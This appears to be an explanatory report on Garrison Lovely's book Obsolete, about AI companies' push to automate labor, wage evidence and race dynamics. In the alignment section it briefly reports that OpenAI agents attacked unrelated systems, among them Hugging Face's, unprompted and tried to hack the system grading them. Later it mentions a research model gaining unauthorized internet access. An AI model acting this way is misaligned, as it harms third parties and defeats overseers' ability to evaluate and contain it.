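# Obsolete: Garrison Lovely's book on the race to build superintelligence

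## What is Obsolete, and how did it grow out of Lovely's reporting?

*Obsolete* is the first book by the journalist Garrison Lovely, and it is about artificial intelligence (AI). In the subtitle, he describes a "Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us" and offers to explain how to stop it. OR Books, an independent press, published it in autumn 2026 with the American magazine *The Nation*. Lovely argues that a small group of people, backed by very rich companies, is trying to build machines that can do all human work, an effort he calls the Obsoleting Project. He thinks almost nobody else wants this, and that the public can and should stop it. The book shares its name with a newsletter in which he was already reporting on the same companies.

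Lovely is a freelance journalist who lives in Brooklyn. Omidyar Network's profile *Garrison Lovely*, from his time as reporter in residence at the philanthropic group, describes him as covering the overlap of AI risk, economics and geopolitics. He has also written about his experiences at the consulting firm McKinsey. For Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, he has written about prisons and argued that longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions today, is compatible with socialism. In Patrick McKenzie's podcast interview *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, he described himself as "on the left" and serious about AI safety. By his own account, few people on the left were engaging with AI in that way when he started.

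### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, though there is no agreed threshold. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Many researchers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence. They reason that an AI able to match human scientists at research could run in millions of copies, each working faster than a person, and that its owners would use those copies to build a better AI.

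In the technical sense, alignment means making an AI system do what its makers or users intend. In the normative sense, it means choosing the right aims for the system. An AI that carries out a dictator's orders is aligned only in the technical sense.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, nearly half put the chance of such an outcome from advanced AI at 10 percent or more. Lovely cited that figure in the magazine article where he first set out much of the book's material.

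### The Jacobin cover story

That article, Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, came out in January 2024 as the cover story of an issue on AI. Lovely worked on it for five months and interviewed or corresponded with three dozen people. He opened with two men who were not much troubled by AI succeeding humanity. Larry Page, a cofounder of Google, considers superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution." Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it for good results), had said that "we should not resist succession."

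Lovely then sorted the debate over existential risk into three camps. People in AI safety believe that AGI is possible, may be close, and could kill everyone. The boosters, among them the investor Marc Andreessen, also believe AGI is possible, but they expect it to bring abundance and worry mainly that regulators will stifle it. People in AI ethics doubt that AGI is near, or even feasible, and want attention on the harms that biased and unreliable systems already cause. The safety camp therefore shares the boosters' view of what the technology could become and the ethics camp's view that it should be restrained. Lovely thought the bitter quarrel between safety and ethics hid a more meaningful divide between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human.

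The ethics camp's main complaint was that talk of extinction "takes the air out of the room," as somebody put it to Lovely. He told McKenzie that research published since the article counts against this. People who read arguments about existential risk become more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Press coverage of AI bias has also grown since ChatGPT appeared, though coverage of existential risk has grown more. Lovely conceded that attention and political capital are finite, and that a Congress occupied with extinction has less time for bias. His evidence concerns readers' worries and press coverage, so it doesn't really address a complaint about lawmakers' time.

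The passage on work mattered most for the later book. Lovely wrote that a compliant AGI would be "the worker capitalists dream of", since it would need no bathroom breaks, could not unionize and would cost only the computation. He took this further in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a This Is Hell! radio interview about the article. He said that if somebody builds an AGI that can replace most human labor, there will be far fewer jobs and more production, and who gets the surplus becomes a political question. OpenAI had pledged that everything above a hundredfold return on investment would go to its nonprofit. Lovely objected that no mechanism existed to make the company share that money with the world, so the public had to take its word.

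Lovely was writing for leftists. In his introduction to *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, an interview for the magazine *Current Affairs*, Robinson presented the cover story as an explanation of how leftists should think about the risks of AI. Part of Lovely's message was criticism of socialists who would not seriously consider what future systems could do. He thought they were giving up their say in the rules that governments and companies were settling.

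### The newsletter

On the introductory page of his newsletter *Obsolete*, Lovely says it covers the intersection of capitalism, geopolitics and AI. He explains the name much as he later opened the book, by saying that very rich and powerful organizations are working on machines that would do everything better than people can. He also calls the Jacobin story "the best sneak preview of the book I'm writing." He thinks it "far from clear" that the companies will succeed. He asks readers to examine them critically as part of a wider effort to understand and govern advanced AI, a milder request than his later demand that the companies stop.

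Lovely used the newsletter to follow, month by month, what AI companies did when their promises became expensive to keep. One section of the site is devoted to OpenAI's restructuring. The company had a nonprofit at its head, a founding mission to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity," and caps on what investors could earn, which were behind the pledge Lovely had distrusted on the radio. In a series of posts, he covered OpenAI's attempt to get out of that arrangement, including a previously unreported letter in which the company defended its plan and attacked its critics. On October 28, 2025, in a post called "The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era," he reported that key regulators had agreed, with some conditions, to let OpenAI drop the profit caps and restructure as a for-profit.

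Other posts covered similar conduct at other AI companies. One was about a company that released a model it classified as risky without meeting requirements it had promised to meet. Another was about a class action over pirated books that exposed an AI company to penalties large enough to bankrupt it. This reporting bears on one of the book's claims, that competing companies will do only as much for safety as helps them compete. But it consists of particular cases, and a reader could object that a reporter looking for broken promises would find some even if the industry kept most of them.

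On December 15, 2025, Lovely told newsletter subscribers about his new article for *MIT Technology Review* on the state of AI safety. For the article, he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He also drew on conversations with all five for the book. He didn't publish in the newsletter again until April 9, 2026, when he apologized for his absence and announced that he had finished the book.

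By that summer, Lovely was drawing on the book for his journalism. On August 4, 2026, he told subscribers in *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know* that the argument of his latest *TIME* article came from the forthcoming book.

### What the book added

Lovely put the work on the book at "nearly three years" in the April 2026 announcement, *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*. (Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, and the quotation is from an early reader, the existential risk scholar Luke Kemp.) Nearly three years before April 2026 is around the middle of 2023, which is also roughly when Lovely must have begun the five months of research for Jacobin. It seems likely that Lovely started the article and the book at about the same time and finished the article first.

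Lovely reports having hundreds of conversations with AI researchers, advocates and industry insiders for the book, compared with three dozen for the Jacobin article. He names eleven of these people. Bengio, the AI ethics researcher Deborah Raji, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety, had already talked to him for the article. The eleven also include the economist Daron Acemoğlu and Shane Legg, a cofounder of the AI lab DeepMind. Most are known for warning about catastrophic risk. Raji and Acemoğlu focus on other questions about AI, and Legg is the only one who leads work at a major AI company. The names come from a preorder announcement, so they are a poor guide to the full set of interviews, but they suggest whose arguments Lovely expected to interest readers.

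He also wanted the book to reach further than the article had. He aimed to bring newcomers up to date, "especially skeptics and lefties," while still telling insiders something new, and he hoped it might do for AI what Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* did for environmentalism. The book offers insiders new terms, including the Alignment Polycrisis (his four-layer account of the alignment problem) and AI reform (his name for a position between AI safety and AI skepticism). It also offers all readers a program for action. Lovely wrote that he wrestled most with what to do about the Obsoleting Project, and that he had been tempted by modest proposals before he settled on calling for a stop.

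The book still has the cover story's economic emphasis. Jacobin's review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), observes that other recent authors had written about the subject from workers' perspective, whereas Lovely takes a bird's-eye view and treats obsolescence "as a problem of political economy."

### Titles, dates and formats

*Obsolete* changed its subtitle several times and came out about a year after the first dates booksellers gave for it. As *Power, Profit, and the Race for Machine Superintelligence*, it was due in autumn 2025. Tomlinsons listed it for October 2, and the New Zealand supplier Library Supply listed it for November 26. The Nile, another New Zealand seller, listed it for June 23, 2026 with a second subtitle, about a race to "Replace Humanity." By April 2026, "Humanity" had become "You." On its preorder page, OR Books promised copies in May, and Lovely gave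 June 23 for the wide release. He later changed the headline of his April post from "Ships in May" to "Ships in August."

The final wording is "Replace Us." The exact date of the American release is unclear. Lovely told McKenzie before publication that it would be September 15, and TheBookCo's listing, based on distributor data from May 2026, gives the same date. Libristo's Hungarian listing gave an expected date of September 29, though that may not be the American date. Lovely's post "My Book Obsolete is Available Now!" went out on September 30, which fits the later date somewhat better. For Britain, Agenda Bookshop, which lists *Obsolete* from the UK publisher's stock, gives October 29.

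| Subtitle | Date given | Pages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Power, Profit, and the Race for Machine Superintelligence* | October 2, 2025 | – | Tomlinsons |
| The same | November 26, 2025 | 200 | Library Supply |
| *… Race to Replace Humanity—and How to Stop It* | June 23, 2026 | 200 | The Nile |
| *… Race to Replace You—and How to Stop It* | Shipping in May 2026, wide release June 23 | 300 | OR Books, Lovely |
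| – | September 15, 2026 (US) | 370 | TheBookCo |
| *… Race to Replace Us—and How to Stop It* | September 15, 2026 | – | McKenzie |
| – | September 29, 2026 | – | Libristo |
| – | October 29, 2026 (UK) | – | Agenda Bookshop |

The 200-page count is probably left over from the first catalogue entry. The listing of *Obsolete* at the Canadian chain Indigo still showed that count and the small page size of the 2025 listings alongside a date of September 25, 2026, while TheBookCo and Agenda Bookshop give a larger format. The book is a paperback, and Lovely's website for it also offers an e-book and an audiobook.

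### From the first description to the finished contents

The first catalogue description of Lovely's *Obsolete*, which the Australian retailer Sanity still used in 2026, consisted mostly of questions. Several were about states and war: what China and the US want from AI, why it has become the front line of a "brewing Cold War," how killer robots could change the balance of power, and how AI could keep authoritarian regimes stable. Two others were about why the left had mostly ignored or dismissed existential risk, and what it "can and should" do about it.

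The table of contents that Lovely published in April 2026 lists a prologue and eighteen chapters. Part 1, "What You've Heard," covers common questions and objections in chapters such as "Is AI a Bubble?" and "Will the Robots Take Our Jobs?" Its fourth chapter is "Just Unplug It," a retort Lovely had already answered in Jacobin by remarking that the New York Stock Exchange might be easier to unplug. An interlude, "Moving Fast and Breaking Minds," precedes Part 2, "How It Could Go," whose five chapters include "The Problems with the Alignment Problem" and "The Best-Case Scenario." Part 3, "What to Do," consists of "Stopping the Obsoleting Project," "Actually Democratic AI" and "What Should the Rest of Us Do About It?"

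That last title is nearly the same as the closing question of the old description, with "the rest of us" in place of "the left." No chapter title mentions the left, China or war. The book still covers geopolitics, since rivalry between states is the fourth layer of the Alignment Polycrisis, but the topic no longer has its own heading. The old question of whether AGI is inevitable still does, in Chapter 9.

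Chapter titles are weak evidence of what the chapters argue, so the rest of this report bases its account of Lovely's argument on his posts, the published extracts, his interviews and the reviews.

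## What does the book say AI companies are trying to build?

Lovely says AI companies are trying to build a machine that produces labor, whereas other machines produce goods or services. He asks readers to think of artificial general intelligence (AGI) this way in the book's prologue. He thinks the term hides this because it leads people to picture a mind like their own and argue about whether a computer can really think. He calls the machine the Obsoleting Machine and the effort to build it the Obsoleting Project. The Project includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and he added the chipmaker Nvidia on McKenzie's podcast.

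Lovely also complains that "AGI" has been "abused past the point of usefulness," in *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an extract from the first chapter. McKenzie has a similar doubt. When he studied computer science, the accepted test of machine intelligence was whether a computer could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Chatbots now do so easily, and people have stopped talking about the test. With Lovely's term, "Obsoleting Machine," an observer could at least check whether employers still need people. But the term is loaded, since a reader who agrees to use it has already accepted a good part of his argument.

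Lovely says the Obsoleting Machine doesn't exist yet. He compares the models of early 2026 to a consultant you can hire only once: each consultant reads the notes left by earlier ones, does a limited amount of work and is then replaced. The Obsoleting Machine would join a team indefinitely and do a whole job. Even with such a machine, he expects some livelihoods to survive where customers prefer a human or the law protects the job. His publisher is less careful and describes a machine that replaces human labor, "all of it."

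### From a labor machine to falling wages

The argument starts from the limits of human workers, who take a long time to raise and educate, need food and shelter, and can each do only so much. Owners have replaced some labor with capital for centuries, as when tractors replaced scythes, but somebody still had to drive the tractor. With a machine that produces labor, an owner who wanted more work done could just buy more machines. Lovely told McKenzie that in that case "output goes to the moon and wages crater," though he added that it wouldn't be quite that simple.

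Money that now goes to workers would then go to whoever owned the machines. This is why Lovely calls the Project "an inequality engine," meant to turn capital into "other people's unemployment." He finds this especially galling because the companies built their models out of humanity's collective work. *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), an extract from the book that Jacobin ran on October 1, compares the outcome to musical chairs. A person's place in the economy would depend on what they happened to own when their work stopped being worth paying for.

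An example that is not from the book shows what this argument depends on. Suppose an employer pays a worker $30 an hour, and a new machine can do an hour of the same work for $2. If employers can buy as much machine work as they like at that price, they have no reason to pay a person more than $2 an hour. The worker can accept $2 or look for work that the machine can't do, and a true Obsoleting Machine would leave very little of that. The $28 saved goes to the employer, to the machine's owner or, if firms compete hard, to customers through lower prices. Lower prices would make a $2 wage go further, but probably not far enough to cover rent.

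The answer changes if computing power is scarce. Suppose the machine still costs $2 an hour to run, but a drug company will pay $50 for the same hour of computing. The owner of the chips will rent them to the drug company, and the first employer will go on paying a person $30. The wage could even rise, up to $50. But the gap between $2 and $50 also gives chipmakers a strong reason to make more chips. As the supply grows, the rental price falls, and so does the most a worker can charge.

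The effect on workers also depends on whether some tasks still need people. Suppose a job takes ten hours and the machine can do nine of them. The cost of the job falls from $300 to $48, with $18 for the machine and $30 for one hour of a person's time. If the lower price brings in more than ten times as many orders, there is more human work than before, and wages may go up. If it brings in only three times as many, 70 percent of the human hours disappear. Once the machine can do the tenth hour as well, the job costs $20, and nobody will pay a person $30 for any part of it. Lovely makes the related point that the difference between automating 99.9 percent of a process and all of it can be vast.

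Economists have modeled these cases more formally. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh treat work as a collection of tasks that machines take over in order of complexity. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If machines eventually do everything, wages collapse, and they can fall even before then if automation outpaces capital accumulation. Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), assumes that computing can do all valuable work and concludes that wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what a person does. That could be a decent wage if computing stays expensive. But labor's share of national income still shrinks toward zero in Restrepo's model, so Lovely's claim about who ends up with the wealth is better supported than his claim that wages collapse.

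McKenzie wasn't sure that the machine makes labor. As he sees it, somebody turns a crank and "cognition comes out." The conversation moved on before Lovely answered, but the distinction matters because a job usually involves more than thinking. McKenzie gave the example of a video game he had made. The models wrote nearly all the code, but he made many of the important engineering decisions, and the models weren't much good at judging whether the game was fun. His project resembles the ten-hour job with an hour left for a person. His objection seems right about the products on sale today but weaker against the goal, since a company that could sell unlimited cognition would try to use it for the remaining decisions and for controlling robots. McKenzie also thinks that people have already lost to machines at writing code, a skill that employers paid as much as $600,000 a year for.

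A more common objection is that new jobs will appear. Baron Public Affairs' *Not the AI Revolution You Are Looking For* (2026) quotes Andreessen's view that stories of AI job losses "are all fake," because higher productivity will increase demand and bring a jobs boom. Lovely dismisses such assurances as "bromides" because the companies want systems so far ahead of people that we would have little hope of competing. New jobs help workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than the machine can. Andreessen could well be right about machines that do part of the work, and history supports him there, but his argument fails for a complete Obsoleting Machine with plenty of computing power.

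### What the companies intend

Everything so far describes what would happen if the machine worked. Lovely also claims that the companies intend to build it and might succeed, but his evidence is much stronger for the first claim than for the second.

Lovely's main evidence is OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Jacobin's reviewer agrees with him that the companies have been remarkably candid, and reads OpenAI's mission as an attempt to free capital from its dependence on workers. The definition itself requires only the ability to outperform people at "most" such work, and it doesn't mention dismissing anyone. But if a company offers better work than people can do, at a lower price, its customers are unlikely to keep employing people to do it.

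The writer Cory Doctorow, a prominent critic of the AI boom, agrees with Lovely about what the companies are selling but expects much less of the product. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Doctorow says the companies promise investors that an AI will do your job, your boss will fire you, and the boss and the AI company will each take half of your salary. For a worker on $30 an hour, each would get $15 an hour.

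Not everybody in the Project describes it this way. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense." Huang argues that AI increases the demand for labor. He may not be the best judge, since his company sells chips, but Lovely's claim of candor fits OpenAI better than Nvidia.

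The Jacobin extract is more about the customers. Lovely begins with Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English inventor who designed forerunners of the computer. In the decades before Britain abolished slavery in the West Indies in 1833, a serious question was how to get enough production out of free and rebellious industrial workers. Babbage proposed watching them closely and splitting their work into standard, measurable tasks, as a step toward automating it altogether. Lovely takes this from an essay by the AI scholar Meredith Whittaker, who traces these methods of control to plantations. Automation also gave employers a way to replace strikers. This history makes the motive for automation look old and ordinary, but it doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI wants.

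For evidence about the present, Lovely relies on a 2025 World Economic Forum survey of more than 1,000 large employers. More than 40 percent planned to cut staff by 2030 because of automation. Bengio told Lovely that the chief executives he meets will automate jobs "as fast as they possibly can." The Forum's headline for the report was 78 million new job opportunities by 2030. That figure is net (170 million jobs gained minus 92 million lost) and covers economic changes well beyond AI. The survey is therefore good evidence that many employers want to automate, but it does not support the idea that work is about to run out.

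An essay from the Hoover Institution names Lovely as one of the "prophets" who set machines against humans, and argues that AI's fate will depend on the uses people design for it. Lovely would agree that people can choose, since he wrote a book about how to stop the companies, but he objects that very few people are making the choices.

### Is it happening yet?

Lovely cites company valuations as a sign that firms now create more wealth with fewer people. According to the Jacobin extract, the most valuable companies of recent decades were worth between $3.5 million and $30 million per employee. Nvidia is worth more than $100 million per employee, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI between $140 million and $167 million. But a valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so these figures would be just as high if investors were wrong about AI. The figures also leave out people who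 work for suppliers, such as those who manufacture Nvidia's chips.

The forecast he cites has a similar weakness. In mid-2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Amodei knows the technology well, but he also sells it. It is too early to say he was wrong, since the five years run until 2030. However, Fairlie and Wu note that Altman had expected more job displacement by now than has occurred.

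The best evidence in the extract comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly data on millions of American workers from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. The paper sorts occupations by exposure, meaning roughly how much of the work AI could do, and follows employment by age from late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It finds that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell 16 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. The analysis controls for shocks to whole firms, so a bad year at a company that employs many young programmers wouldn't count as an effect of AI.

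A photo caption with the Jacobin extract misstates this result, saying that employment for these workers "fell 16 percent in just over a year." The 16 percent is a relative decline over nearly three years. The actual number of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by 6 percent between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older workers in those jobs grew by 6 to 9 percent.

The gap has since widened to 19 percent as of June 2026, up from 15 percent a year earlier by the same measure, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026). Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81, a gap of 19 percent). So about half of the gap comes from growth in the other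 occupations. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than firing more, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Base pay has hardly changed, so these data don't show the effect on wages that Lovely predicted.

Critics blamed interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and the effects of remote work. Brynjolfsson answered some of these objections in *‘It’s not going away’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, are among the least exposed to AI, and the pattern remains when the researchers exclude the technology industry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list doubts that are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys.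 They call their results descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. They see no widespread displacement across the economy.

Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among young US graduates in summer 2026. They used the US government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is highest in summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so they compared June to August 2026 with the same months in earlier years. They also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

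The two results can both be true. A graduate who can't get hired as a programmer and takes a job in a less exposed occupation counts as employed in the household survey. In the payroll data, the same person widens the gap twice, because the exposed group has one fewer worker and the less exposed group has one more. That graduate may well be worse off, and Lovely has reason to care about that. But one would expect this effect from a tool that does some junior tasks, which is far from a machine that makes labor. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, the journalist Merchant (2026) thinks that AI is so far mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them.

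### The bubble objection

Many of the readers Lovely most wants to reach think AI is a bubble. In *AI doomerism is misplaced*, Farah (2026) presents Cory Doctorow's case that AI's dominance isn't inevitable and asks what it will take to pop the bubble. In *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*, Jain (2026) notes that Doctorow is aware of the "manic circular financing" behind the industry, in which, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips.

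A product can be useful even if investors have paid too much for it, and railways kept running after railway shares crashed. Lovely answers the charge of hype with evidence of what the models can do. The nonprofit METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete half of the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The best model managed tasks of about 50 minutes in March 2025 and just under 12 hours in February 2026. He acknowledges the measure's limits. Most of the tasks involve programming, and in one METR study, the maintainers of real software projects rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed automatic tests. Correcting for that would cut the 12 hours to about 1.75. METR also found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, but when it repeated the experiment later that year, returning participants were nearly 20 percent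 faster with AI. The trend matters more than any one of these figures, which were already months old when the book came out.

Lovely's second answer is that if today's methods turn out to be a dead end, the Project will put its enlarged resources into finding new ones. This is less convincing, because those resources come largely from investors, who might not pay for another route to the Obsoleting Machine after losing a fortune on the first. Lovely says the unprecedented money going into the Project is the best reason to believe it might succeed, so a crash would weaken his case even if the technology kept working.

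## Why does the book say competition makes the danger worse?

Investors are funding several rival companies, and each wants to build superintelligence first. Many officials in Washington also want an American company to build it before a Chinese one does. Lovely thinks this rivalry is part of the alignment problem, which researchers have mostly treated as a problem about machines and what to ask of them. He calls the larger problem the Alignment Polycrisis and divides it into four layers.

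### The four layers

The first two layers are technical and normative alignment. Technical alignment failed in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them.

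The normative layer includes the question of whose wishes count, since an employer and an employee may want opposite things from the same system. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues observe in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* that much alignment research considers a single agent or treats humanity "as a monolith."

In the economic layer, Lovely expects unregulated competitors to do only as much alignment work as helps them compete. A company will fix a chatbot that ignores instructions, because the flaw loses customers. It has much less reason to pay for protection against harms to strangers, or harms that might come years later. According to Jacobin's reviewer, Lovely blames competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability for both the chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves and the possible catastrophes of AGI.

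The geopolitical layer is the fear of foreign adversaries. Lovely says people often invoke this fear cynically, and it drives a "self-fulfilling race to the bottom."

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Lovely concludes that solving alignment is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for dealing with the harms of the Obsoleting Project, meaning that people could avoid those harms without solving alignment and could still suffer them after solving it.

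Lovely is right that technical alignment isn't sufficient. Even if researchers found a method that made every AI do exactly what its owner intended, an owner could still dismiss the staff, and a dictator would have a perfectly obedient police force. If the method added six months to training, a company that skipped it might also reach the market first. Lovely's claim is less clear if the solution includes the normative layer, because companies that wanted the right things would presumably care what happened to workers. But a less scrupulous rival could still force them to hurry. Solving all four layers would probably be sufficient, though "alignment" would then mean little more than everything going well.

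Lovely thinks that stopping is the only adequate answer, and alignment isn't necessary if nobody builds an Obsoleting Machine. But if any company started again, even in ten years, it would still need to solve alignment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far less capable than an Obsoleting Machine, so banning the machine wouldn't solve the alignment problem in today's systems.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the premise, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." If he is right that somebody will build superintelligence, alignment is necessary. This half of Lovely's claim therefore depends on whether a lasting stop is possible.

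### Two companies in a hurry

The economic layer resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. The following example is not from the book, and its numbers are invented.

Two companies compete for $10 billion in profit. If they move at the same speed, each gets $5 billion. If only one hurries, it gets $8 billion and the careful one gets $2 billion. Hurrying also raises the chance of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, so each company that hurries costs both companies an expected $2 billion.

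| Illustration: profit of A, profit of B ($ billions) | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A hurries** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A earns 6 by hurrying and 5 by being careful. If B hurries, A earns 1 by hurrying and 0 by being careful. A does better by hurrying in both cases, and so does B, so they both hurry and earn 1 each. They would each earn 5 if both were careful. They would agree to that, but each would then gain by breaking the agreement.

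The result depends on how much of the market a company can win by hurrying. Suppose customers care about safety, so a company that hurries alone gets only $6 billion of the profit and leaves its careful rival $4 billion. After expected accident costs, the hurrying company earns $4 billion, less than the $5 billion it would earn if it were careful too. The careful company earns $2 billion, more than the $1 billion it would earn by hurrying as well. With these numbers, both companies choose to be careful whenever hurrying alone would bring in less than $7 billion of the profit.

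A law can have the same effect. Any penalty for hurrying, such as a regulator's fine or damages paid to victims, makes care the better choice if it costs the company more than $1 billion on average. The average matters because companies don't always get caught. A $10 billion fine that has a 5 percent chance of being imposed costs only $0.5 billion on average, which isn't enough, but a 20 percent chance raises the average to $2 billion.

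Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each AI company, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, responds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up.

Evaluators could still help by making the companies' promises verifiable, which is the main reason Amodei values them. The table assumes that the companies choose once, but real companies choose repeatedly. A company that breaks an agreement gains 1 in the first year and loses 4 in every later year if its rival starts hurrying too. That is a good reason to keep the agreement, provided each company can see what the other is doing. The reason disappears if a company believes that the first to build AGI will win for good, since there would be no later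 years to worry about.

The companies must also think that hurrying adds only a modest risk to themselves. If each expected to lose more than $3 billion from its own haste, it would slow down without any regulator. This makes the industry's behavior a little puzzling. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes this along with Coxon's charge that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly. An executive who believed AI could kill everyone could still rationally hurry if they assumed that a rival would build the dangerous system anyway.

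### What the companies did in 2026

Some people in the industry now describe their position in much the same terms as the table. Amodei concedes that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. The Center for American Progress notes that their letter left the mechanisms for pacing undefined. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that in September Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, responded favorably to Amodei's proposal to slow down. This is what one would expect if every company would prefer that all of them be careful. But a rule that slows everybody down also tends to protect whoever is ahead, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning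 the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei doesn't think companies only race to the bottom. He says Anthropic has created a "Race to the Top," in which safety helps a company attract employees and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. Once a few people have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. In the table, this would shift profit toward the careful company. The evidence is mostly his own word. It also fits Lovely's economic layer, since a practice that wins recruits helps a company compete. Lovely's claim can explain almost any good deed this way, so cases in which safety was expensive are a better test of it.

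One such case, which supports Lovely's argument, came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The organizers of a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, relays Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Company A reasons the same way when it expects B to hurry.

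OpenAI's conduct in the autumn is weak evidence against Lovely's argument. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. A company that always hurried would not have paused while its competitors were free to carry on. But the pause lasted eleven days and followed a containment failure, and a company might well accept a delay that short to avoid a more expensive accident.

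Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is a similar case. Anthropic made the promise before any law required it, and has since begun working with the evaluators. It gives up some secrecy by doing so, but the promise doesn't by itself slow the company down.

### The arms race with China

Lovely was already writing about AI competition between the US and China in 2024. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a November 2024 post in his Obsolete newsletter, is about the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission's top recommendation was a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI."

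Lovely looked for the evidence in the 793-page report and found none. AGI came up only a handful of times, always in the parts that recommended racing to build it. He then turned to China's 2017 plan for AI, which hawks often quote for its goal of leading the world by 2030. The plan's target for the Chinese industry was about $190 billion by his conversion. He cited a market forecast of $224 billion for the American industry in 2030. To him this looked like an ordinary industrial ambition, with no sign of a plan for superintelligence.

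Lovely compared the commission's warning to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. In fact, the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the Americans had dozens. He argued that the hawks hadn't shown that China was racing, but he didn't claim that it definitely wasn't.

With the payoffs in the table, each side hurries whatever it believes about the other, so false alarms about China would make no difference. A race could be self-fulfilling if hurrying alone were worth less, say 4 instead of 6. Each country would then do best by being careful if it expected the other to be careful (5 against 4), and by hurrying if it expected the other to hurry (1 against 0). An American official who wrongly convinced Congress that China was racing could start an American program, which would give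 China a good reason to begin its own.

In a comment that Lovely added to the post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern gave a reason to think that hurrying alone is worth less. A country that reached AGI first might have a year or two before others copied it, but Gwern saw no plan for using that time, short of sabotage or war. Amodei's view is closer to the original table. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were about even, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead, because the technology has so much economic and military value.

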